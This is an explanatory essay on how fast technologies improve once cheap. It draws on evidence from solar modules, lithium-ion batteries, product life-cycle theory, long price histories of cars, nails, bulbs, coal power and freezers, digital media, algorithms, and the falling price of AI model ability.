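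It is uncertain how much of the research was paid for by sales. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the decline. To get that figure, they add the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that private firms did half of the research and that private and public money were equally effective. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would be about a third. They also estimate that up to 23% of the decline came from developments outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, for instance, solar firms mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, so part of the decline came from experience with a different product.

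How much of the fall in costs is attributed to each cause depends heavily on the model. Gregory Nemet's 2006 study attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while the later study by Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as plants grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues assumed that only costs other than materials do.

Some of these gains can't recur on the same scale. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, and another thousandfold increase in plant size would mean a single factory making a million megawatts of modules a year. Kavlak and colleagues calculated what would happen if plants grew tenfold, yield reached 100% and every other factor improved by 25%. Cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, about a 2.3-fold fall, compared with the 27-fold fall since 1980.

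### Lithium-ion batteries

Lithium-ion batteries provide more direct evidence about improvement after a product reaches the market, because their price record begins in 1991, when they were first sold commercially. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) combined dozens of data series in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* and found that the inflation-adjusted price per kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97% since then. Between 1992 and 2016, the price fell by 13% a year, or by 20% with each doubling of the number of cells sold.

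Price per kilowatt-hour leaves out energy density, which rose in the best cells from about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 to more than 700 in 2018. To include it, Ziegler and Trancik defined a battery's service as its storage capacity multiplied by its energy density, so a cell that stores the same energy in half the volume counts as providing twice the service.

| What counts as improvement, 1992–2016 | Yearly fall in price | k | Learning rate | Time to become ten times better |
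|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 13.1% | 0.14 | 20% | 16 years |
| Storage capacity and energy density | 17.1% | 0.19 | 27% | 12 years |

The right rate depends on the use. A phone maker has little space and would pay for compactness, but a household with room on the garage wall might not, so the slower rate is the better guide for home batteries. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that work on making cells compact may have slowed the fall in price, so batteries designed only for stationary use might get cheaper faster. They gave capacity and density equal weight because they lacked data on what buyers wanted, and they call their formula a first attempt.

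Their comparison of cell shapes fits poorly with a simple version of Wright's law. Yearly sales of cylindrical cells grew about 2,500-fold after 1992, while sales of all cells grew about 12,600-fold. Yet prices for both groups fell by 13% a year. The learning rate for cylindrical cells is higher, at 24%, because their prices fell just as fast with less growth in sales. The equal pace could support the view that technologies improve at a steady yearly rate. However, the two groups overlap and share many inventions, so cylindrical cells probably benefited from experience with other shapes.

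MIT's *Reasons behind lithium ion batteries rapid cost decline* reports that research and development produced most of the cost reduction over a period of roughly 20 years that began five years after the batteries went on sale. Some analysts had expected research to contribute less once the batteries were on the market. The finding fits the idea that sales pay for research, though it doesn't show how much of this research would have happened without those sales.

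Estimates of battery learning rates also depend on the data used. Earlier studies of small cells reported rates from 14% to 30%, and Ziegler and Trancik found a similarly wide spread within their own data when they changed the first and last years. When they extended the price trends from the various studies, the projected dates for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour differed by almost 20 years.

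## The view that improvement slows once a product is cheap and standardised

Some economists and management researchers think a product improves fastest while its makers still disagree about its basic design. Suppose twenty firms sell home batteries with different chemistries, shapes and connectors. Buyers come to prefer one kind, the other firms copy it or close, and the survivors build large factories to make it cheaply. By then engineers have found the easiest improvements, and a major change would mean rebuilding the factory. On this view, the battery's k falls some years after its mass-market year.

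### From many designs to one

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the best-known version of this argument in the 1970s. As Utterback describes it in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, a new product is usually crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something a small group of buyers badly wants. Small firms make it with skilled workers and general-purpose tools, so they can change the design cheaply. Nobody yet knows which qualities matter most to buyers, and firms try very different designs.

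As makers and users gain experience, this uncertainty shrinks. Research becomes a safer investment because a firm knows what it is aiming at, and Utterback thinks the benefits of research probably peak in this middle period. Sales grow enough for firms to standardise production, and their methods change quickly. Makers then settle on a standard form, called a dominant design. Examples include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and freezers, and the standardised diesel locomotive. From then on, firms compete mainly on price, and their research shifts from better products to cheaper production. Murmann and Frenken (2006) describe this shift as one of the central ideas in writing on dominant designs.

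Once a product is standardised, large improvements become harder, mostly because the factory's machines suit only that product and each step of production depends on the others. Even a minor change can force alterations all along the line, and these are expensive and usually expected to bring little benefit. Makers therefore keep to small improvements, and bigger changes tend to come from equipment suppliers or from outside firms that have no factory to protect.

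Ford followed this sequence. Between 1905 and 1909 the company developed and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, in a workshop that relied on craftsmen. It then settled on the Model T and within 15 years was making 2 million engines of that design a year. The car changed only in small ways during those years. The number of American car makers peaked at 75 in 1923, and 23 of them closed or merged in the next two years.

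Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, attributes the move towards cheaper production to the growth of firms. As the surviving firms grow, they have more reason to look for savings on each unit, because each saving applies to more units.

A shift from making products better to making them cheaper does not in itself lower k, which includes both kinds of gain. For k to fall, both kinds of gain have to shrink, which Utterback expects once a product and its factory are fully standardised. He expects prices to fall rapidly in the middle period, while the product is spreading to new groups of buyers. His theory therefore fits a product that improves quickly for some years after its mass-market year and then slows.

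Utterback calls these ideas hypotheses, and some of his evidence consists of counts of major innovations, which can be a poor guide to how fast a product improves. Eight of 13 major product innovations in semiconductors between 1950 and 1968 came in the first seven years, when the industry made less than 5% of the period's sales. But chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law for decades afterwards. There were also no major innovations in airliner design between the Douglas DC-3 in 1936 and the jets of the 1950s, but small refinements to the DC-3 halved the operating cost of carrying a passenger one mile. A halving over about 20 years gives a k of roughly 0.035.

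### Prices as industries age

In a broader 1982 study, Michael Gort and Steven Klepper followed 46 products from their first sale and divided each industry's history into five stages by the number of firms in it. In their account, newcomers enter a young industry because they bring useful knowledge from outside. Later, the established firms hold most of the useful knowledge, so fewer newcomers enter and the weaker firms leave.

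Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, retested their findings with data up to 1991, including inflation-adjusted prices for 17 products. The average price fell by almost 10% in the first year after a product went on sale, but by less than 1% a year after 30 years. For 13 of the 17 products, the slowdown was statistically significant. Agarwal summarised each price record with a curve:

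log price = a − b × age + c × age²

Here age is the number of years since the product went on sale, and a, b and c are constants that differ between products. The yearly fall in price is b − 2c × age. For ballpoint pens, b is 0.108 and c is 0.0014, so the price fell by about 10% in the first year and by 2.4% in the thirtieth.

The average overstates the slowdown for most products because a few prices, including that of jet engines, were rising after 30 years. Agarwal's published equations imply that the median product's price fell by about 8% a year at first and was still falling by a little over 2% a year after 30 years.

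These prices are not adjusted for quality. Agarwal argues that adjusting them would strengthen the results, because products such as video recorders improved greatly. An adjustment would make the total improvement larger, but might make the slowdown larger or smaller. If Abernathy and Utterback are right that makers concentrate on quality early and on price later, the true slowdown was sharper than the one in the price data. But *Technology Evolution* (2012) describes the opposite pattern, most prominently in electronics. Once a product does more than its buyers need, firms compete by adding performance at a fairly stable price. A price series would then show stagnation even though k was still well above zero.

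Growth in the quantity sold also slowed, from an average of 28% in the first year to less than 5% after 30 years. Wright's law would also predict slower price falls as a market becomes saturated, so Agarwal's data support the claim that improvement slows but do not show that standardisation is the reason.

The patent data fit the life cycle less closely than the price data. The yearly number of patents rose and then fell, as expected, for 15 of 20 high-technology products but only 6 of 11 others. For 11 of the 20 high-technology products, patenting peaked while the number of firms was already falling, so firms kept inventing after many of their rivals had left. Agarwal suggests that competition may have become fiercer, or that firms were patenting many minor improvements because the major ones had already been made.

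A fall in the number of firms does not prove that improvement has slowed. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, used Gort and Klepper's data to compare how quickly a product's price fell with how soon the number of firms began to shrink. Penicillin prices fell by 57% a year and the decline in firms began after seven years, whereas zip prices fell by 4% a year and the decline began after 63 years. Jovanovic and Tse explain the link with a model in which technology keeps improving at a constant rate even while many firms leave. Newer machines drive down the product's price until an old machine no longer earns enough to cover its upkeep, and some owners then leave the industry instead of replacing it. A machine that at first earns five times its upkeep reaches that point after 32 years if prices fall at a continuous rate of 5% a year, and after eight years if they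 fall at 20%.

### Physical limits and the S-curve

A separate argument for slowing comes from physics. A technology's performance sometimes follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then flattening out. The flattening may come from a physical limit. A power station, for example, can't get more electricity out of coal than the energy the coal contains.

In the simplest S-curve, the improvement rate falls in proportion to how much of the possible performance engineers have already reached:

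k = r × (1 − Q/L)

Q is current performance, L is the limit, and r is the rate of improvement when Q is far below L. Suppose that r is 0.10 and that $1,000 can never buy more than 100 kilowatt-hours of storage. The rate k is then 0.095 when $1,000 buys 5 kilowatt-hours, 0.05 when it buys 50, and 0.01 when it buys 90. Going from 5 to 50 kilowatt-hours takes 29 years, compared with 23 if there were no limit, and going from 50 to 90 takes another 22.

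In this formula, the slowdown depends on how close a product is to its limit, not on its price or the number of firms that make it. A cheap product far below its limit would keep improving. But the limit is often hard to identify, because many limits apply only to one design. For example, the materials in lithium-ion cells set their maximum energy density, and a cell made from different materials would have a different maximum.

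### Six products with long records

The histories of individual products show the timing in more detail. The mass-market years given here are judgements based on prices, sales or methods of production.

**Cars.** Raff and Trajtenberg (1997), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by 5% a year between 1906 and 1940, and faster in the first 8 to 12 years. Ford announced the Model T in October 1908 at $850 and sold 10,607 in the first year, according to Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*. That is a small number for a mass market, so 1914, the year after Ford introduced the moving assembly line, seems a better date for when cars reached one. With that date, k was above 0.05 before 1914 and below 0.05 from then until 1940. Raff and Trajtenberg also find that most of the change between 1906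 and 1982 came before 1940, so k can't have averaged more than about 0.04 from 1940 to 1982.

The slowdown fits the life cycle, but not perfectly. The Model T was already the dominant design in 1909, so at least five of the years of fast improvement came after the dominant design had appeared. Raff and Trajtenberg attribute 60% of the fall in quality-adjusted prices to better production and 40% to better cars, so product improvement remained important.

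The price of the Model T also fell very quickly, from $850 to $290 for the touring version by 1925, according to the blog Chicago Boyz. That gives a k of 0.063, or about 0.10 after allowing for inflation, since American prices roughly doubled over the same years. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) note in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the car's cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive models. So a design that hardly changed could still improve rapidly in performance per dollar.

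**Light.** The electric bulb had settled into a standard form by 1909, after makers had introduced the tungsten filament and the vacuum bulb. Utterback reports that by 1955 the price of a 60-watt bulb had fallen from $1.60 to $0.20, its light output had risen by 175%, and the labour needed to make it had fallen from 3 minutes to 0.18. A dollar spent on bulbs therefore bought 22 times as much light, which gives a k of 0.067, or about 0.09 after allowing for inflation. These figures can't show whether improvement slowed, because they include no rate for the years before 1909 and only an average for the 46 years after. They do show that small changes can improve a standardised household product more than twentyfold.

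Most of the cost of electric light, however, is electricity. A 60-watt bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours in 1,000 hours. Even at 2 cents each, these cost $1.20, six times the price of the 1955 bulb. The light from each unit of electricity grew at a rate of only 0.022 a year. Coal-fired electricity became cheaper at about 0.034 a year for most of the same period, so the cost of the electricity for an hour of light at a given brightness fell at roughly 0.056 a year. In 1996, William Nordhaus took this approach much further by tracking the price of light through a long succession of lamps. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites his study among the evidence for steady exponential improvement.

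Nails are a useful test because their form and quality have hardly changed in three centuries, so their prices need little correction for quality. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, finds that nail prices fell about tenfold relative to consumer prices from the late 1700s to the middle of the twentieth century. If the fall lasted from 1790 to 1950, k was 0.014. The mass market for nails can reasonably be dated to the early 1800s, when machine-cut nails replaced hand-forged ones, but too little of the fall came before then to calculate a separate rate for the earlier period. In the version published in 2022, Sichel reports that real prices have risen since the middle of the twentieth century, because materials became more expensive and makers facing competition from imports turned to specialised nails.

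Nail makers' labour productivity rose much faster than the price of nails fell, because making nails also takes metal and machines. According to Sichel's conference slides, a worker now produces 3,500 times as many nails a minute as at the start of the record. Conversable Economist's *the price of nails* (2012) quotes an earlier estimate by Sichel that labour productivity grew by nearly 5% a year, with most of the change between 1790 and 1940.

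**Coal-fired electricity.** McNerney and colleagues reconstructed the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States. In 2006 dollars, it fell from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to nearly 5 cents by 2006, so k was 0.034 for the first period and −0.013 for the second. Plants stood idle much more often before 1940, perhaps partly because few devices used electricity. If 1940 is taken as the rough year electricity reached the mass market, the cost kept falling for another 30 years.

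More than half of the fall before 1970 came from thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. It rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to about 33% around 1960 and has stayed there since. The steam cycle of a typical modern plant has a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that to 32%. American plants were therefore already near what their design allowed. Efficiency had risen more than tenfold, but raising the average from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by only 23%.

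The rise in cost after 1970 had other causes. Higher construction costs account for 88% of it. Plants became more expensive to build as new laws required pollution-control equipment, interest rates rose, and construction took longer, although McNerney and colleagues consider this increase only partly explained. Coal prices also jumped in the 1970s, as buyers sought substitutes for oil and expected a miners' strike.

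**Refrigerators.** The best price record is for home freezers, which use the same kind of sealed cooling unit as refrigerators. They went on sale in 1946, and Agarwal's price data begin in 1947, which is close enough to serve as the mass-market year. The number of makers peaked in 1956. On Agarwal's curve, k averaged 0.044 up to that year and 0.026 from then until 1991. Sales growth also slowed and, on Agarwal's curve, had stopped by about 1977, so a saturated market could explain some of the fall in k.

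Triulzi and Magee's k of 0.29 for DNA sequencing covers the whole record. Laboratories and hospitals are the main buyers, so sequencing has no clear mass-market year, and this rate is not a test of the life-cycle view.

In the table, an asterisk marks a rate calculated from a source's figures; the other rate comes directly from the source.

| Product and measure | Mass-market year | k before | k after | Main causes of any change |
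|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, quality-adjusted price | 1914, after the moving assembly line | Above 0.05* (from 1906) | Below 0.05* (to 1940); at most 0.04* (1940–1982) | Unclear; a settled design and a fuller market are both possible |
| Light bulbs, light output per dollar of bulb | 1909, when the tungsten bulb was in place | No figure | 0.067*, or about 0.09* after inflation (to 1955) | No change measurable |
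| Nails, real price | Early 1800s, when machines replaced hand forging | No figure | 0.014* (about 1790–1950), then below zero* | Dearer materials, specialised nails |
| Coal-fired electricity, real cost | About 1940, when plants ran more steadily | 0.034* (1902–1970, so partly after) | −0.013* (1970–2006) | Efficiency limit, building costs, pollution rules |
| Home freezers, real price | 1947, near the start of household sales | No figure | 0.044* (to 1956), then 0.026* (to 1991) | Unclear; sales also slowed |
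| DNA sequencing, bases read per dollar | None yet | 0.29 (whole record) | No figure | Not testable |

### What the cases have in common

Nails and electricity both ran into costs that better manufacturing could do little about. The arithmetic works like this. Suppose that a home battery costs $1,000, of which $200 is for raw materials whose price never changes, while all the other costs fall at a rate of 0.10. After t years the cost is

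200 + 800 exp(−0.10t)

At first k is 0.08. After ten years the battery costs $494 and k is 0.06, and after 30 years it costs $240 and k is below 0.02. The makers cut the reducible part of the cost at the same rate throughout, but that part becomes a smaller share of the total. Unless they use less material or a cheaper one, they can never cut the price more than fivefold.

The cost of fuel limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can become. McNerney and colleagues found that the price of coal had fluctuated for 130 years with no long-term trend, whereas the cost of building plants had followed long trends. If plants became steadily cheaper to build again, fuel would make up more and more of the total cost, and the price of coal would eventually determine the price of electricity. This implies that forecasters should check what makes up a product's cost before extending its trend. A product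 whose cost is mostly fuel or metal has less room to improve than one whose cost is mostly processing.

A new design can restart improvement. After the DC-3, airliners advanced by refinement until jets arrived from a different line of development. LEDs have replaced the filament bulb and give several times as much light for the same electricity. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest in the years after about 2007, when machines that read millions of fragments at once began to replace the older method. Nail making went from forging to cutting to wire, so even its modest long-run rate of improvement covers three methods of production. Utterback expects this kind of renewal. He thinks firms with a settled product and a specialised factory are most exposed to an invention from outside. The life-cycle view therefore mainly describes the period between one design and the next, and it offers no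 way to predict how long that period will last.

Rules and prices can also change which qualities improve. American refrigerators used more and more electricity until the early 1970s, then much less. Electricity prices were rising, and California, followed by the federal government, limited how much a new model could use. This fits the idea that makers had neglected efficiency because few buyers paid attention to it. But higher prices and regulation came close together, so the history alone doesn't show how much each contributed, and makers might have found some of the savings anyway.

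Coal plants show how the same process can look like decline. Citing earlier research, McNerney and colleagues report that equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers about 6%. A measure that counted cleaner air as part of the product would show a smaller rise in cost after 1970. McNerney and colleagues conclude that a cost trend may hold only while the standards for a product stay the same. The same caution applies to the end of the Model T, when Ford moved to better cars that cost more.

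### Whether the flattening lasts

Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drives, disputed the idea that S-curves reveal natural limits. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I* (1992) reports that some firms got far more performance than others from the same kinds of component. Firms may have stopped working on a component because they expected it to mature, in which case the forecast caused the lack of progress. Singh and colleagues cite his finding that the flattening was specific to individual firms. They also cite Rebecca Henderson's 1995 study of the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips, where an apparent flattening did not persist.

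Singh and colleagues add that most studies reporting S-curves cover too short a time, and that a short stretch of an irregular exponential trend can look like an S-curve. The random-walk model of solar prices gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. With an average fall of 0.10 a year and yearly shocks of 0.15, about 7% of five-year periods would show no fall at all, even though the underlying pace never changed. For a slower technology, with an average fall of 0.03 and shocks of 0.10, the share is about 25%.

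This reply works well against short plateaus in a single company or component. It works less well against coal-fired electricity, where American efficiency stayed flat for about 50 years, much too long to be bad luck. However, average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, so the American plateau partly reflected a national choice between spending on fuel and spending on better plants. Christensen and Henderson also studied components of electronic products, where firms were competing hard on performance. Their findings may not carry over to products like nails, whose buyers aren't looking for better performance.

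The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Magee's group follows a function, such as lighting, across successive designs, while life-cycle researchers usually follow one product. Improvement in filament bulbs could therefore slow while lighting as a whole kept improving at the same rate. A household deciding whether to wait for a better battery needs to know whether a replacement design is likely to arrive in time, and neither approach can predict that for a particular product.

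Six cases are too few to establish whether improvement slows once a product is cheap and standardised. Cars, nails, coal-fired electricity and freezers all improved more slowly later in their records. If slowing down and speeding up were equally likely, all four would slow by chance one time in 16. But these are old products, which have had longer to slow down than most, and researchers chose them because their histories were long or instructive. Only the car record can be compared before and after the mass-market year, and even that date is open to dispute. The slowdown came about 30 years after the product became common in homes for electricity, and more than a century after for nails, so becoming cheap is unlikely to have caused it directly.

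Agarwal's 17 products are a better basis for a forecast, even though their prices don't account for quality. If the price of a home battery followed the median product, with k falling evenly from 0.08 to 0.024 over 30 years, a dollar would buy nearly five times as much storage at the end as at the start. If k stayed at 0.08, it would buy eleven times as much.

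## The view that nearly free copying speeds improvement

On this view, products that people can copy for almost nothing improve faster than products that need a factory. A home battery contains a program that charges it when electricity is cheap. A student could write a better version of that program, and every battery could run it the next day.

Cheap copying could speed up improvement in several ways. More people can try, because they need little money to start. A failed program wastes its author's time but leaves no unsold stock. Users report faults within hours, so a corrected version can follow within days. Every household can have the best program, whereas the best battery factory can supply only a limited number of homes.

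### What more attempts can achieve

Suppose charging programs save a household $100 a year on average. The savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20, and nobody can tell in advance which programs will do well.

| Programs tried | Expected yearly saving from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 10 | $131 |
| 100 | $150 |
| 1,000 | $165 |
| 10,000 | $177 |

The average program is no better in the last row than in the first. Households gain because they can all switch to the best program, provided they can find out which it is. The gain also depends on developers being poor at predicting quality. If they could predict it perfectly, they would write the best program first, and none of the other 9,999 would be better.

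If the quality of programs follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts improves the best program by less than the one before. More attempts help far more when quality has a long upper tail. For example, if each doubling of the quality bar leaves a quarter as many programs that meet it, ten times as many attempts make the best program about 3.2 times as good.

Neither pattern produces steady improvement by itself. If 1,000 unrelated programs appear every year, each year's best will be about as good as the last. For gains to compound, developers have to start from the best existing program and improve it. Suppose that n teams do this, and that everyone stops R times a year to copy the best version so far. If a team's work is as likely to make the program worse as better, the improvement rate is

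k = S × m × √R

Here S is the typical spread in what one team achieves in a year, and m is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n teams beats the average. For ten teams m is 1.54, so with a spread of 5% and one round of copying a year, k is 0.077. With 120 teams, m is about 2.57 and k rises to 0.13. If the original ten teams instead copy the best version every month, k is 0.27.

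In this example, monthly sharing more than triples the pace with no extra work, while having twelve times as many teams less than doubles it. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a month is long enough to tell which version is best and that there is always room to improve. Still, the example suggests that quick feedback and sharing may matter more than the number of people trying.

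### Music, books, films and television

Songs and novels mostly don't improve on one another as programs do, so they let us test only the benefit of more attempts. Joel Waldfogel's *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (2017) brings together several years of research on what happened when digital technology made such works cheap to produce and distribute. A music industry body estimated in 2010 that launching an album by a new artist in the traditional way cost $1 million. By then, a musician could record a song on a computer and put it on iTunes for about $10.

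Before this change, record labels, publishers and studios decided what reached the public. In Waldfogel's model, a label estimates how much a record will earn and releases it if the estimate exceeds the cost. When costs fall, the label or the musician can release records with lower estimates. Some of these records become hits because forecasts in these industries are poor, and only about 5% to 10% of new works earn back their costs. If the estimates were always right, every added record would sell less than the worst seller released before costs fell.

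Waldfogel checked whether these works make up a growing share of the successes. He identified them roughly, by whether they came from outside the companies that had traditionally chosen what to release.

| Medium | New works | Successes from outside the traditional companies |
|---|---|---|
| Music | About 50,000 songs in 1988, almost 350,000 in 2007 | Independent labels had 12% of top-selling albums in 2000 and 35% in 2010 |
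| Films | About 500 American features in 1990, nearly 3,000 in 2010 | Independent films earned 20% of cinema and DVD revenue in 2000 and about 40% in 2012 |
| Books | About 85,000 self-published titles in 2008, almost 400,000 in 2012 | Self-published books were none of the bestsellers in 2007 and over 10% in 2014 |
| Television | About 100 new American series in 2000, more than 250 a year by 2017 | Channels other than the old networks and HBO had under 10% of top-rated shows in 1970 and about 75% in 2010 |

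The marker works best for self-published books, since publishers had little part in them. It works less well for television, where some newer channels and streaming services spend heavily on their shows. It also works less well for music, since an independent label may sign a musician whom a major label would once have taken.

Measuring whether the works got better is harder. For music, Waldfogel combined a few dozen critics' lists of the best albums of all time and counted how many acclaimed albums came from each year. This index was flat after 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared. He also looked at which music people kept listening to. Radio stations play recent songs more than old ones, so he estimated how quickly airplay fades with age and checked whether stations played songs from some years more than their age would predict. By this measure, and by a similar one based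 on sales, music released after 1999 was clearly better than music from the 1990s.

Critics and listeners therefore disagree about whether music improved, but neither measure shows a decline, even though piracy had helped to cut the American recording industry's revenue by more than half. Nearly free copying can take away the money that pays for new work, but in music the fall in costs seems to have at least made up for that loss.

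The evidence on films and television suggests that more good work is being made. The number of films scoring at least 87 out of 100 on Rotten Tomatoes, which combines critics' reviews, rose from fewer than 40 in 1993 to 100 in 2012. The number of films made grew at least as fast, so acclaimed films did not become a larger share of the total. Viewers' ratings of 13,439 American television series show that the ratings of new series became more spread out over the years and the top 25 of each year got better, as the many-attempts argument predicts.

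Waldfogel also estimated, with Luis Aguiar, how much unpredictability adds to the benefit. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* models a tripling of new music releases, so two-thirds of the releases are additions. If labels could forecast perfectly, the additions would be the two-thirds that sell worst. In practice they are the two-thirds that looked least promising beforehand, which sell about 20 times as much as the worst-selling two-thirds. An earlier version of the paper put the gain to consumers at more than 15 times what it would be under perfect forecasting.

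These multiples compare the value of the added songs under two assumptions about forecasting. They don't mean that music became 20 times better. None of Waldfogel's measures gives a k comparable to the rates for batteries or engines. The number of acclaimed films grew by about 5% a year between 1993 and 2012, but the best film of 2012 may have been no better than the best of 1993.

Critics may also favour recent work, which could make quality seem to rise. Waldfogel's sales measure is less affected by this bias because it draws on what people bought over four decades. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel gave two reasons why the boom might fade. Writers may have been releasing a backlog of books they could not publish before, and streaming services were spending billions of dollars to win customers from one another.

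Good work is also hard to find. Waldfogel's *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* (2015) says that more releases help only if consumers can sift through them. The review site Metacritic covers about 1,000 albums a year, and traditional radio gives wide exposure to about 300 artists, so professional critics and broadcasters don't cover most new music. Early luck may then decide which songs people hear, because listeners follow other listeners.

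Sifting good products from bad may nevertheless have become easier. In Waldfogel's example, a radio station with 100,000 listeners plays a song ten times to learn whether people like it, which takes a million listens. A streaming service can try the song on one person at a time. A charging program is even easier to judge, because the household can see its savings on the electricity bill.

### How fast algorithms improve

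Programmers can build on earlier programs, so improvements can compound. Estimates based on patents suggest that some kinds of software improve by more than 200% a year, but that figure is an extrapolation. Researchers have directly measured improvement in algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use. Anyone can copy an algorithm for free as soon as it is published, so its whole record is direct evidence of how fast something improves once it is cheap.

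*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the methods that solve one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new method as an improvement if, in the worst case, its number of steps grows more slowly than before as the problem gets bigger. For example, a simple way of sorting n names takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n log n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for 1,000 names and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

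The measured rate therefore depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Median yearly improvement | k | Time to become ten times better | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 0.06 | 40 years | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 0.14 | 16 years | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 0.25 | 9 years | 43% |

Improvement rates vary widely around the median. Almost half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these problems were first solved by trying every possibility, which is impractical for all but tiny cases. The best layout for a search tree, for example, was found this way until 1971, when Donald Knuth published a far faster method and two other researchers published one that was faster still. The enormous average rates partly reflect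 how slow the first methods were.

Half of the families improved slowly, so free copying is not enough to make a technology improve quickly. Some of the slow families could not improve because researchers had already found a method that is provably the best possible. Others may have attracted little interest. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade, perhaps because they had already found the easier improvements.

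Sherry and Thompson probably understate progress in practical software. They leave out approximate methods, which are often good enough, and their definition of improvement excludes a new version of a program that runs twice as fast on every problem. But an algorithm can also be faster in theory than in practice. As far as Sherry and Thompson knew, some very fast methods for multiplying large tables of numbers had never been turned into working programs, because they are faster only at impractical sizes.

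An older study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), looked at practical performance in six areas. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists them as solvers for logic puzzles, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a type of planning problem), and some forms of machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to improvement as better hardware. If hardware was doubling in power every two years and the comparison is on a logarithmic scale, k for algorithms is about 0.17 to 0.35.

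Grace found mostly small gains that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps. Both results can be right. A chess program, for example, gets stronger through hundreds of small adjustments, which Sherry and Thompson's definition excludes. The areas Grace studied may also have been unusually successful. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming came to attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other planning problems was less consistent. The same summary describes steeply diminishing gains in machine learning's accuracy, but progress over the following decade made that finding out of date.

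### The falling price of AI ability

The argument only partly fits AI models. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy for almost nothing, but running it takes expensive chips, so each use costs money. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Researchers therefore measure improvement by choosing a level of ability, such as a test score, and tracking the lowest price at which anyone sells it. Most of this evidence is direct because it comes from the years since ChatGPT brought language models to the mass market at the end of 2022.

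In 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly for $0.12 per million tokens, about a 300-fold drop in price in 21 months. Epoch AI's fitted trend for GPT-4's level of performance on these questions was a 40-fold drop per year. Across all the tests and performance levels, the drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

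Price per token can mislead because newer models often "reason" at length before answering, which uses many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole test. They kept the models that offered a better score or a lower cost than any earlier model, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell about 5-fold a year for the science questions and 12-fold for competition mathematics. The central estimate for software engineering tasks was also about 5-fold, but it rests on only 13 observations, and the uncertainty range includes no fall at all.

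Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that costs fall very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and says that Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was not ideal evidence. In one of its examples, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, and a newer model in December needed about 5 million. Because the newer model costs more per token, the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. In September 2026, a headline in Epoch AI's newsletter put the fall at 13-fold a year, the rate its researchers Emberson and Roodman had estimated for the cost of completing tasks since 2023.

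*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much lower figure, based on a price index for the whole market. Zhu adjusted prices for quality by estimating how much more sellers charge for a more capable model at a given time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. All of the fall came in 2025, mostly in a few months when companies released new models.

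| What the estimate follows | Period | Yearly fall in price | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per token for a given test score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| Cost of running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Cost of completing given tasks | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |

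Part of the gap comes from how Zhu's index values quality. In that market, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost only about 1.75 times as much. When models improve by that amount and prices stay the same, the index records a 43% fall in price, even if the better model can do tasks that no model could do before. The other studies track the lowest price of reaching one fixed level of capability, which starts out very high if only the largest models can reach that level.

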